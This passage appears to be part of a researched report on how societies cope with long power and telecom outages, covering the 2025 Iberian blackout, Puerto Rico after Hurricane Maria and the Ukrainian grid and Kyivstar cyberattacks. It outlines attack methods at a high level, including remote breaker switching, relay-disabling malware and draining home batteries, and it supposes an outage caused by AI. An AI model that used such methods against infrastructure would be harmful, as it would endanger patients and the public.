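Communication failures slowed the restoration of power. The main grid operators' own telephones kept working, but voice links failed at local distribution companies and power plants. Some distribution companies also could not switch their substations remotely, even after electricity had reached the substations. They had to send crews, and the control rooms then had trouble reaching those crews. Restoring the grid depended on telephones that themselves needed the grid, the same circular dependence as in the case of the hospital that cannot telephone for fuel.

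The expert panel recommended that grid operators and the most important plants have voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without the public networks, and that they run realistic black-start tests every three years. Twenty-four hours would have been enough in 2025, but it would leave little margin if engineers also had to check every control computer before using it, or if an attacker kept falsifying the measurements, a risk Ukrainian grid engineers have faced since 2015.

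### What stopped, and when

Electrical equipment without backup power stopped at 12:33. Traffic lights went dark, lifts stopped between floors, metro stations closed, and electric trains halted on the line. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) compiles reports from emergency medical staff around the country. It describes many minor road accidents, ambulances stuck in traffic, and so many people trapped in lifts that fire and rescue teams could not keep up. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel, which soon worried ambulance managers.

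Card terminals and cash machines failed, so people could spend only the notes and coins they already had. Shops with electronic tills and doors sometimes had to close even to customers with cash.

Mobile networks lasted longer. Each mast worked until its battery or generator fuel ran out, so coverage disappeared in patches during the afternoon. A mast with four hours of battery would have stopped working at about 16:30. By about 17:00, power had returned only to parts of ten regions (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The masts still working were overloaded. Emergency calls to 112 can use any company's mast, but in some areas even these did not connect. Landlines helped less than they once would have, because fibre lines, unlike the copper lines they are replacing, do not carry power to the phone.

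The authorities sent no mass text alerts, and patchy coverage would have kept many people from receiving one.

Water supply was less of a problem, because a reasonably full water tower can keep supplying water through a ten-hour outage. But in blocks of flats that rely on electric pumps, the upper floors lose pressure at once, however full the tower is.

Hospitals switched to generators, and in many, scans and patient records remained available. Some suspended routine work. Patients at home were in greater danger. A typical home oxygen machine has no battery, and a portable one lasts between two and eight hours. Most patients who use these machines also have a spare oxygen cylinder, but cylinder sizes vary. During the afternoon, many travelled to hospitals to find a socket, and emergency departments that were already short of staff had to make room for them. Off-duty staff could not help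 if nobody could reach them by telephone.

No Spanish emergency medical service had a plan for a blackout. Some had older VHF radios that would have worked without the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how. This supports the view of the ITU's experts that a fallback becomes less reliable when people stop practising it.

The evidence about what the public used instead is mostly anecdotal. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) include a press photograph of a man in Barcelona selling battery-powered radios and torches. Radios were valuable because broadcasters with generators could still reach people who had lost internet access. People without a radio relied on a neighbour's set or a car radio. Commuters walked home, sometimes for hours, and drivers took turns at junctions where the traffic lights were out. None of this needed much preparation, but most of it would have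 been harder in a heatwave or on a second day.

### Deaths

The official count is eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, though one press count reached ten. Six of the Spanish deaths were in Galicia, where three members of one family in Taboadela died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a faulty petrol generator. The seventh was in a house fire in Madrid that injured 13 others. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists these cases, which do not seem to include a 46-year-old woman in Alzira, near Valencia, whose death Castro-Delgado and colleagues attribute to the failure of her ventilator.

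Generators and flames that people used in place of electricity caused four of the eight deaths in the official count.

Such counts miss people who died because an ambulance came late or a carer could not reach them. Researchers look for these deaths by estimating how many people would have died anyway and subtracting that from the number who did. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. To see how unusual this was, they repeated the calculation for 162 spring days in six different years and got a higher result for 11 of them. The blackout also cut the monitoring system off from the civil registries for a few days, though the missing records arrived later.

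Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) did a more thorough analysis in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. They built three statistical models from deaths in 22 regions between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for temperature, public holidays, the season and the COVID-19 pandemic. They used the model that best reproduced known daily deaths to predict deaths in the week of the blackout.

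For Spain they estimated 167 excess deaths over three days, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 300. Almost all came on the two days after the blackout, and 98 were among women aged 85 or older. They found no clear excess in Portugal, where they estimated 6 excess deaths, with a range from 65 fewer to 73 more. Their figure of 2.4 percent for the Spanish increase looks too low, because García-García's team expected about 3,500 deaths over those three days, and 167 more would be an increase of nearly 5 percent.

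Over a full week, the estimated excess falls to 72 deaths, with a range that includes zero. Some who died may have been so frail that the blackout brought their deaths forward by only a few days. The longer period also adds days with little connection to the blackout, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The blackout most likely killed many more people than the official count, probably between a few dozen and 300, most of them very old. Without the causes of death, nobody can say how the blackout killed them, but Konstantinoudis and Riou suspect interrupted home nursing and trouble in care homes.

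Bad weather would probably have made the effects of the blackout worse. Deaths reportedly rose by about 11 percent over three days when a typhoon cut off electricity in Tokyo in 2019.

### Do people panic or loot?

The limited published evidence suggests that people stayed calm during the blackout, though many expect a long power cut to end in panic and looting. Investigators of the blackout concentrated on the grid and on deaths, so little has been published about crime. Castro-Delgado and colleagues list traffic accidents, trapped lift passengers and patients with failing equipment among the burdens on emergency services, but not disorder. They also praise the cooperation between medical teams, police, firefighters and utilities. By Wednesday the Spanish authorities had lifted the state of emergency in every region except Valencia, which had asked to keep it.

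Emergency calls are a poor guide. In Asturias the total fell slightly, but Castro-Delgado and colleagues suspect that people could not get through.

Sociologists have studied panic in disasters since the 1950s. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, defined panic in 1954 as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for others. He found that it was rare and occurred only when people believed they might soon be trapped, felt powerless and felt that nobody would help them. A crowded building on fire can meet these conditions, but a city without power seldom does, because people have no immediate danger to flee and their neighbours are in the same position.

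Panic is easier to dismiss under this narrow definition, which excludes a rush to buy fuel or bottled water. Such a rush can empty shops even though each buyer is acting sensibly, and planners should expect that kind of shortage.

Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes also compared looting in natural disasters with looting in riots. After disasters, looting was uncommon, and looters usually acted alone and in secret, often coming from outside the area. In riots, local people looted openly and in groups, with some support from those around them.

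New York has had both peaceful and violent blackouts. In November 1965, a blackout across much of the north-eastern United States left the city dark overnight, with very little crime. On July 13, 1977, lightning set off a failure that cut the city's power for about 25 hours. People looted or damaged some 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested nearly 3,800 people. In August 2003, the power failed again, for more than a day in some districts, but the city stayed largely peaceful.

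Timing is a more plausible explanation for the difference than darkness or heat. The 1965 and 2003 blackouts began in the late afternoon, when shopkeepers were still at work and could lock up or stand guard. The 1977 blackout began after 9:30 p.m., when most shops were shut and their owners had gone home. Darkness can't explain the difference, since all three blackouts lasted through a night. August 2003 was also hot, which weakens the popular explanation that heat was to blame in 1977.

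The city was also in a much worse state in 1977. Unemployment was high in the neighbourhoods with the most looting, and a financial crisis had led the city to lay off thousands of police officers two years earlier. The police department called in off-duty officers but told them to report to the station nearest their homes, which for many was far from the trouble. Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter studied the arrests and interviewed participants for their 1979 book *Blackout Looting!*. It describes experienced thieves starting within minutes, followed by teenagers and then by ordinary residents who saw that nobody was stopping them.

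Their account suggests that the first hour matters a great deal, and that the blackout was more an opportunity for looting than its cause. Poverty alone does not explain the looting, because the same neighbourhoods were poor on other nights and most of their residents did not loot on this one. The event looks much more like the riots Quarantelli and Dynes describe than the disasters they describe.

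Expecting disorder can itself do harm. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to stop search and rescue and deal with looters instead. Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues later argued that exaggerated reports of lawlessness had encouraged officials to treat survivors as a threat. In a blackout, officials who fear panic may also hold back information, even though people without telephone or television need it more than usual.

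People stayed calm during the blackouts in Spain, Portugal and New York, but each ended in little more than a day, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave in longer ones. Quarantelli recognised an exception in St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, where Hurricane Hugo led to large-scale looting in 1989. He attributed the looting to extreme inequality, local tolerance of petty theft and a police force that had largely stopped working, on an island so badly damaged that residents did not know when help would come.

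## Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria: months without electricity

The blackouts in Spain, Portugal and New York ended before most hospitals ran out of fuel or most patients ran out of medicine. In Puerto Rico, a US territory in the Caribbean with about 3.3 million people at the time, electricity stayed off for months after Hurricane Maria struck on September 20, 2017. The power company reconnected its last customers 328 days after the storm. *Power Restored to Last Neighborhood in Puerto Rico Affected by Hurricane Maria* (Morris, 2018) calls this the longest continuous blackout in US history. The storm also wrecked roads, roofs and telephone masts, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the loss of electricity.

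### Rebuilding the grid

The grid was in poor condition before Maria. PREPA, the public power company, had filed for bankruptcy that summer, and Hurricane Irma had cut off about two-thirds of its 1.5 million customers two weeks earlier. Maria then disabled 80 percent of the network, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Crews first had to put poles and wires back up, whereas Spanish engineers had restarted a largely intact grid. Most of the working power plants were in the south, so crews had to repair long lines across the island before they could supply San Juan, the capital, in the north.

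| Date | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| September 20, 2017 | Nearly all customers lose power |
| October 2017 | Power plants generate 17 percent as much electricity as in August |
| About October 20 | 9 of 68 hospitals have grid power again |
| Late December | Almost a third of the island still has no electricity |
| April 2018 | About 96 percent of customers have power, and 62,000 are waiting |
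| August 14, 2018 | PREPA reconnects two families in the mountains near Ponce |

Crews spent more than two weeks building access roads and raising poles for those two families, according to The Week's *Officials in Puerto Rico say power has finally been restored*. PREPA then announced that all customers had power. Hoyos (2018) notes in *Nearly 1 year after Hurricane Maria, 100 percent of customers have power* that PREPA did not count homes too damaged to receive electricity. Some customers in the El Yunque rainforest were also still waiting for power.

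Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, followed the recovery from space by measuring how brightly each neighbourhood was lit at night. They divided the first six months into three stages and calculated

days without electricity = Σ (1 − *Lᵢ*/*L*₀) × *Dᵢ*

where *Lᵢ* is the brightness in stage *i*, *L*₀ is the brightness before the storm, and *Dᵢ* is the length of the stage in days. This is the same area measure that earthquake engineers use for resilience, expressed in days of complete outage. Urban municipalities lost an average of 115 days and rural ones 131. Spain lost about 0.4 days in April 2025, so Puerto Rico's loss was roughly 300 times as large. The comparison is rough because satellites mostly see street lights, which often came back later than hospitals and shops.

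Crews prioritized repairs that would reconnect the most people. This was sensible, but in the larger cities it left many poor residents waiting longest. Newer and wealthier developments often had underground cables and a single connection to the grid, so one repair could restore power to a whole estate. Poorer residents were more likely to live in older, detached houses with overhead lines and many separate connections. In these cities, households in areas that recovered in the first two months earned almost twice as much as those in areas that recovered later.

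### Telephones, water and pharmacies

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués et al., 2018) reports a survey of households across the island in early 2018. In the 102 days from the storm to the end of December, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Few households were close to these averages, especially in remote areas, where services tended to return either fairly quickly or not for months. In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households went the whole period without electricity.

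In an outage lasting months, the size of a buffer matters much less than how reliably someone can refill it. A hospital with fuel for 72 hours needs about 30 full tanks to get through three months. Its generator, probably bought for short emergencies, also has to run the whole time.

*The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* (Andrade, Cordova et al., 2022) reports fuel shortages in all ten of the poorer municipalities it covers, based on interviews in 2019 with 40 mayors, emergency workers, and community and religious leaders. Landslides and debris delayed the first diesel deliveries by a week to a month. In one municipality, the hospital stayed open on the night of the storm, but its generator failed soon afterwards, and the mayor heard nothing from the hospital's managers for five days. Another mayor ran a clinic on limited hours because its old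 generator could not run around the clock. The replacement arrived 84 days after the hurricane.

Water pumps needed diesel too. Five of the ten municipalities had areas without tap water for more than three months, and pharmacies closed in six. Many people had prepared for a much shorter emergency. Andrade and colleagues note that official advice often tells patients to keep three to seven days of medicine at home.

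### Two estimates of the deaths

In December 2017 the official death toll stood at 64. It covered deaths the storm caused directly, such as drownings or deaths in collapsing buildings. A patient whose oxygen machine stopped in November would usually not have been counted. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* found that most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster, and some feared legal trouble if they blamed the hurricane.

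The outage also slowed the counting of deaths. The death registry's computers were offline, so staff worked on paper and supervisors carried certificates to San Juan. Once the registry was working again, its staff saw far more deaths than the usual 75 or so a day, but few certificates mentioned the hurricane. The total number of deaths showed that the official hurricane toll was too low. In August 2018 the governor raised the toll to 2,975, as Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reported.

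That figure came from the university's study. The Kishore survey had produced a higher estimate three months earlier.

| | Kishore and colleagues | George Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Source of deaths | Interviews with 3,299 households | All registered deaths |
| Period | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | September 2017 to February 2018 |
| Comparison | Same dates in 2016 | Forecast based on deaths from 2010 to 2017 |
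| Excess deaths (95 percent range) | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Excess deaths by end of December | 4,645 | 2,098 (1,872 to 2,315) |

Kishore's team asked one adult in each household who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 18 died before the hurricane and 38 after it. The annual death rate after the storm was therefore

38 / (9,504 × 102/365) = 0.0143

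or 14.3 per thousand people, which was 62 percent higher than in 2016. At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died. The estimate of 4,645 therefore rests on about 15 extra deaths, each standing for roughly 320 across the island. A few more or fewer deaths in the sample would have changed the result by more than a thousand, which is why the range is so wide. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to interview. A correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

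The university's researchers had nearly complete records, so chance affected their result much less. The registry recorded 16,608 deaths in the six months, and their model predicted 13,633 without the hurricane. The prediction was difficult because people were leaving, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. The researchers estimated that the population fell by 8 percent between September and February. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* made a simple comparison with the year before and found a smaller increase of 1,650 deaths over a similar period.

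For the months that both estimates cover, the university's figure of 2,098 is well inside Kishore's range. The university's study gives the better estimate of total deaths, but the survey showed, without using government death records, that the official count of 64 was far too low. This was valuable because the government had stopped releasing those records in December 2017 and had refused the researchers' request for them.

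Researchers still disagree about how long the excess deaths continued. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, fitted a model to monthly death totals and found no substantial excess in November or December. The university's figures imply 827 excess deaths in those two months and 877 in January and February. Estimates for the later months are the most sensitive to assumptions about emigration, because more people had left by then. If the university is right, more than half of the excess deaths came after October, well after the wind and floods had ended.

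### How people died

Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths in Kishore's survey, only about a dozen, to delayed or interrupted medical care, and nobody checked these deaths against medical records. But almost a third of households reported at least one problem getting care, most often that they could not get medicine (14.4 percent) or use breathing equipment that needed electricity (9.5 percent).

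**Oxygen and breathing machines.** Local leaders in eight of the ten municipalities in Andrade's study said people had died because medical equipment at home had no power. Families who owned a generator still had to find fuel. One mayor described a man who queued for hours for generator petrol and came home to find his wife had collapsed. She died before they reached the hospital. Oxygen cylinders could replace the breathing machines, but six municipalities ran short of cylinders.

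Insulin spoils faster when it is warm, and for months people with diabetes had no way to keep it cold. Ice was scarce because making it also takes electricity. Some patients threw away insulin that had warmed, and pharmacies had little to replace it with. Registered deaths from diabetes, heart disease and chronic respiratory disease rose after the storm.

Patients with kidney failure usually need dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood several times a week, using electricity and a lot of clean water. Local leaders told Andrade's team that many dialysis patients had died, and one mayor said more than 100 had died in a single municipality. However, *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* (Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found no increase in the death rate in a national registry of dialysis patients. About 8 percent of these patients normally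 die within six months, so 100 deaths in that time would be normal for a group of about 1,250. A small municipality probably has far fewer dialysis patients than that.

The registry may not include every patient, and leaders may have remembered the worst cases. Even so, the registry is better evidence about numbers than interviews held two years later. Dialysis patients also got unusual help from federal agencies, which made them a priority and sent water, fuel and generators to their clinics. By November 10, 94 percent of the clinics were fully open. Some patients left, and the share who had treatment outside Puerto Rico in the following three months rose from 7.1 to about 13 percent. Patients who depended on oxygen at home were much harder to help, because they were scattered across the island and many had no working telephone.

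Homes without electricity had no working fans or air conditioning, but neither death study measured how many people died of heat. There is clearer evidence of the danger from Florida, where 12 residents of a nursing home died after Hurricane Irma cut off its air conditioning.

In the most remote areas, 8.8 percent of households said they could not reach the 911 emergency number. Patients who could travel often did not know which hospitals were open. One woman with breathing trouble was taken to a closed clinic and died in an ambulance while its crew looked for an open one.

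Leaders in three municipalities also linked suicides to the long outage and to people losing so much at once.

### Storm damage and loss of power

No study has reliably separated deaths caused by the storm from those caused by the outage. Blocked roads could stop ambulances, oxygen deliveries and repair crews, so the storm made the outage longer and more dangerous. The university found that deaths in the poorest third of municipalities were still about 50 percent above the expected level at the end of February. Poor residents often waited longer for electricity, but they also had less money for fuel and travel to a hospital.

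Kishore's survey found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate, even though remote households were without power for longer. This is some evidence against the idea that each extra week without electricity kills more people. But the survey recorded only 38 deaths, so it could easily have missed such a link.

Other events help separate the two causes. Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, studied 54,095 Florida nursing home residents who all went through Hurricane Irma. More than half lost power, and they were more likely than the others to die within 7 days and within 30 days. Stronger winds may explain part of the difference, since they could both cut power and do other damage. Blackouts without a storm have also killed people. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research on the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern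 United States that found a 25 percent increase in deaths from causes other than accidents. That blackout was short, so it can't show how the risk changes over months.

An outage caused by AI would not damage roads or buildings, so lorries could still deliver fuel and oxygen if the suppliers' own computers worked. For that reason, it should kill fewer people than a hurricane that cuts power for equally long. But Puerto Rico could also rely on the mainland, which still had power, to send generators and take in patients. If an attack cut power across most of a country, there might be nowhere to send its patients.

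### What residents organised

Outside help took days or weeks to reach many places, and residents did much of the early work themselves. Neighbours cleared roads, shared generators and cooked together before their food spoiled. In Caguas, south of San Juan, volunteers opened a free community kitchen that became a mutual aid centre, and groups in other towns did the same. In Mariana, a hillside district of Humacao, the kitchen grew out of a decades-old neighbourhood association.

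Amateur radio operators replaced some of the lost telephone service. Their sets can run on car batteries and reach the mainland without phone masts or cables. Local operators passed messages for emergency services and the power company. The American Red Cross brought in about two dozen more operators from the mainland, who sent news of survivors to their relatives.

The best-known example is Casa Pueblo, a community organisation in the mountain town of Adjuntas. It had installed solar panels in 1999, so it had electricity soon after the storm, while the rest of the town had none. Residents came to charge telephones, use breathing machines and keep medicine cold. Casa Pueblo also handed out thousands of solar lamps. It later helped to build a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own, which began supplying more than a dozen businesses in the town centre in 2023. Sharing one set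 of panels makes sense when few people can afford their own, but it doesn't help patients who are too ill to leave home.

Andrade's interviews show more improvised help. Residents shared their medicines, and a mayor's staff searched for oxygen cylinders that other families were not using. Police officers drove back roads to take supplies to a community that had been cut off for two weeks. These efforts probably saved lives, but nobody has measured how many. Places where projects succeeded also attract more attention than places where little happened.

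Some places had fewer resources for coping with the outage. A firefighter in a mountain municipality said working generators were common in town but rare in the countryside, where the outage lasted longest. Landslides cut some settlements off from both their neighbours and the government. Many younger people left. In Kishore's survey, the median age of those who moved out and did not return was 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. This left fewer people to carry water and check on older residents. Places that already had an active association, a kitchen or solar panels could start helping at once, while others had to find people and equipment during the emergency.

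The government had not planned to use such networks. The university's researchers found that government agencies' emergency plans covered nothing stronger than a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest class, while Maria was near the top of the scale. Officials also had no plan for reaching communities by radio or in person if the usual channels failed.

### The grid and home batteries in 2026

Nine years later, the grid is still unreliable. *How daily blackouts became normal in Puerto Rico* (Concepcion, 2026) describes residents who routinely keep battery-powered fans and generators ready. Few large power plants have opened since Maria, and most of the federal money for rebuilding the grid has not arrived. *Puerto Rico's Grid Operator Admits 700–850 MW Shortage* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that power shortages led Luma, the grid operator, to deliberately cut off customers 15 times in July and August,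 almost as often as in the six months from May to October 2025.

Households have changed much more than the grid has. *As outages persist, Puerto Rico finds a way* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) reports that more than 207,000 buildings have rooftop solar panels, 20 times as many as before Maria. Nearly all have a battery, because without one the panels stop working in a blackout. If most of these buildings are homes, about one household in six now has its own power supply. Under the endurance rule, panels with a battery are better than a larger fuel tank, because the sun recharges the battery every day without deliveries. But they help only if the panels survive the storm, and the households that have them are mostly those that could afford them, though charities and federal funds have helped some.

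Luma also draws on the batteries of nearly 115,000 households when its power plants cannot meet demand. Each household typically offers 30 percent of its battery's charge and can opt out through an app. The batteries typically supply enough power for 80,000 homes for four hours at a time. Luma says the scheme has prevented or eased more than 60 outages since June 1. It pays solar companies three times the normal price of electricity for this power and recovers the cost from all customers, including those who cannot afford a battery.

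Sharing also has risks for the household. Hector Ríos, a 75-year-old participant, once lost power in a storm just after Luma had used his battery, and he now opts out when bad weather is forecast. An attacker who gained control of the software could drain thousands of home batteries shortly before cutting off the grid. Owners would be safer if they could set a minimum charge on the battery itself that no remote command could override.

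## Ukraine since 2015: living with repeated attacks on power and telephones

Ukraine's engineers have had to restore power despite hostile interference, which engineers in Spain and Puerto Rico did not face. Russian attackers have used cyberattacks against the country's grid since 2015, and since 2022 Russia has also hit it with missiles and drones, often striking again after crews have finished their repairs.

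### December 2015: the moving cursors

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, staff in Ukrainian control rooms saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how staff watched intruders open circuit breakers at one substation after another. The intruders had changed the passwords, so staff could not log back in.

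The attackers struck three regional power companies within 30 minutes and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. A customer is a metered household or business, so the number of people affected was higher. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia.

The attackers had also prepared to slow the repairs. They wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations. At 6 p.m. one control centre lost its backup power, and its staff could no longer see the state of their network. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's call centre, though accounts differ on which company. Customer calls are one of the few ways a power company can locate outages without its control system, so the fake calls removed an independent check when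 staff needed it.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within six hours, and in some places within three. E&E News, an energy news service, credits Soviet-era manual controls that the companies had never removed. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* also credits the grid's light automation. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, two of the American investigators, give more credit to the staff, who still ran equipment by hand whenever lightning or a breakdown required it. The manual controls and the staff's experience were probably both necessary, since a manual switch is of little use if nobody knows when it is safe to close it.

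The companies were also lucky. Temperatures that day were above 10°C in much of the country, though they are normally below freezing in December. Hospitals kept generators because power cuts were common. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low.

Remote control took far longer to return than electricity did. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) found that the companies were still working their substations by hand more than two months later, and Lee and Conway put the loss of automation at almost a year. The companies had to replace ruined devices, and they did not trust their networks enough to reconnect them. To run 50 substations by hand, with one worker at each around the clock, a company needs about 210 people working 40 hours a week, plus cover for illness and holidays.

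The attack intensified a debate among American engineers about whether they had automated too much. Two months earlier, Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and two colleagues had proposed putting people and non-programmable controls back at the most important sites. They recalled a worker named Fred who used to sleep at his substation and change settings when told to. Cris Thomas, then at Tenable, called the manual approach "a step backward" and preferred better patches and safer code. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, objected that a company with one small territory can send crews everywhere, but one spread across several states may not be able to.

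Edwards's point limits what we can conclude from the Ukrainian recovery. If one crew can reach and restore four substations in six hours, restoring 50 in that time takes 13 crews, and restoring 500 takes 125. American utilities have since worked on a compromise. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes industry plans for running the grid without its digital layer, including keeping the old hand-operated switches. Fairley describes a prototype of a small box that blocks dangerous switching commands. It has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it.

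After the attack, CISA advised that emergency plans should assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", whereas plans for storms assume only that equipment has stopped.

### December 2016: a faster attack and a possible trap

The next attack hit only one substation, north of Kyiv, but it was more important than the earlier targets because it was part of the high-voltage network that supplies the city. According to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017), its controls went offline at 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016, and power returned by 1:05 a.m. The grid operator said at the time that the lost power was about a fifth of what Kyiv was using at that hour, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

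This time software opened the breakers, whereas in 2015 people had done it by moving a mouse. Lee and Conway estimate that work which had taken 20 people 45 minutes now took 45 seconds, and that the attackers could have reused the program at any transmission substation with the same equipment. The program put scarce expertise into a form they could copy, years before AI agents offered another way to do so.

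The attackers may have wanted to cause much more than an hour-long outage. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports the conclusions of Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos, who re-examined the software. One part of it was supposed to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when too much current flows. If operators had then restored power in the usual way, a surge could have damaged the unprotected equipment and extended the outage to months. Errors in the code prevented this. Slowik infers the plan from the software, and he accepts that other safeguards might have stopped the damage anyway.

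If he is right, the attackers in 2016 were counting on the quick manual reconnection that had worked so well in 2015. Crews who suspect an attack therefore need to test the protective equipment before they close a breaker, and each test makes the outage longer.

Russian attackers have since combined the two methods. The security company Mandiant reported that hackers cut power at a Ukrainian substation in October 2022 while missiles were hitting the grid. In January 2024 attackers made heating controllers in Lviv report false measurements, and more than 600 blocks of flats lost heating and hot water for almost two days in freezing weather.

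### Kyivstar, December 2023

On the morning of December 12, 2023, Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, with about 24 million mobile subscribers, lost its mobile and internet services. Attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and personal computers, so the phone masts could not connect calls even though they were undamaged. Illia Vitiuk, head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, says in RTÉ's *Cyber attack on Ukrainian telecoms firm 'a big warning'* (2024) that the attackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. Any backup from those seven months could have contained their tools.

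The Kyivstar outage also affected services that seemed to have little to do with telephones, because their separate owners all relied on the company's network. Air-raid alerts stopped in Bucha, Irpin, Vyshneve and parts of Boryspil, towns near Kyiv (The Kyiv Independent). In 75 other settlements a second warning system took over. Where there was none, police and rescue workers announced alerts through loudspeakers, according to Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator*. PrivatBank warned that some card terminals and cash machines might lose their connection, and workers in Lviv had to switch street lights by hand (Euromaidan Press).

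Ukraine's three main operators opened free roaming between their networks on March 7, 2022, so a customer whose own network failed could use a rival's (TeleGeography, *Ukrainian Telcos*). But the authorities later blocked roaming for Kyivstar's customers at the security service's request, to protect the other networks from overload (UNN, *Kyivstar subscribers blocked access to national roaming to avoid overloading other networks*).

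They had reason to be concerned, because the number of users on Vodafone and Lifecell would have risen by 87 percent if all of Kyivstar's customers had moved across. Vodafone had 19 million subscribers and Lifecell 8.5 million, according to The Record, a cyber security news site. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Vodafone Ukraine struggles with app, payment failures after Kyivstar outage* (2023) describes delays in Vodafone's payment system on the first afternoon. People queued in Kyiv to buy rivals' SIM cards for about $5, and existing customers complained of slow service. Roaming had suited the local damage of 2022, when a network might lose some of its masts, but it could not cope with the sudden loss of the biggest operator.

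About 1.1 million people lived in small towns and villages that only Kyivstar served, so they could not roam on another network or switch to one. Vitiuk said the Ukrainian military was largely unaffected because it did not depend on the phone companies.

| Date in 2023 | State of Kyivstar's network |
|---|---|
| December 12 | Mobile and fixed services fail |
| December 13 | Voice calls start to return at 6 p.m., in stages |
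| December 14 | More than 90 percent of masts work, with voice calls nationwide and mobile data in one region |
| December 19 | 99 percent of masts work, and most services are back |

The first three rows cover only two days, but Kyivstar's owner, VEON, warned in *Kyivstar starts restoring voice services on its network following widespread cyber-attack* that setbacks were possible. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, which has an interest in showing its own success, says that it blocked several further attacks intended to keep customers disconnected for as long as possible, and that the other networks might not have withstood a longer overload. Kyivstar lost about $95 million in revenue by compensating customers, far more than it spent on technical repairs.

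### Rationing electricity under missile strikes

Missiles and drones have cut off far more electricity than hackers have. The 2015 cyberattack cut power to 225,000 customers for at most six hours, a total of no more than 1.35 million customer-hours. A single four-hour cut for a million customers adds up to 4 million customer-hours, and Ukrainians have lived through months of such cuts since October 2022. On November 23, 2022, strikes disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control and blacked out most of the country. By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost about two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to occupation and bombardment.

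**Scheduled cuts.** When supply falls short of demand, grid companies divide customers into groups and publish a timetable that says when each group will have power. Hospitals, water pumps and some other sites stay connected. If *D* is total demand, *S* is the available supply and *C* is the demand of the protected sites, everyone else gets an average of

hours of power per day = 24 × (*S* − *C*) / (*D* − *C*)

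If a city needs 1,000 MW but receives 700, and protected sites use 200 MW, other customers can have power for 15 hours a day. If officials expand the list to sites that use 400 MW in total, the remaining customers get only 12 hours. Ukraine faced this problem, and in late 2025 the government shortened its list of protected sites to free electricity for homes.

A timetable of power cuts lets a family cook before the cut and a workshop move its shifts. It works only while the grid is stable, because operators impose emergency cuts without notice after a heavy strike.

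**Public support points.** In November 2022 the government opened more than 4,000 "Invincibility Points" in schools, public buildings and tents. They offer free heat, water, light, phone charging and internet access. Quality varied at first, and President Zelensky publicly criticised Kyiv's points within days of their opening. When Kyivstar failed a year later, officials in the Kyiv region directed residents to the same points for Wi-Fi, so a fallback designed for power cuts also helped during a mobile network outage. Banks similarly formed a shared network of branches that have their own generators and communications and stay open during blackouts.

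Repeated power cuts drain phone-mast batteries that would last through a single cut. Suppose a battery runs a mast for 4 hours and takes 8 hours to recharge, and the power alternates between 4 hours off and 4 hours on. The mast stays on through the first cut but starts the next with only 2 hours of charge, and from then on it is off for 2 hours in every 8. A 10-hour battery that charges at the same rate runs out during the fifth cut. Ukrainian operators therefore needed batteries that charge faster as well as larger ones. They have fitted many masts with lithium batteries that last up to about ten hours, and they send generators to important sites.

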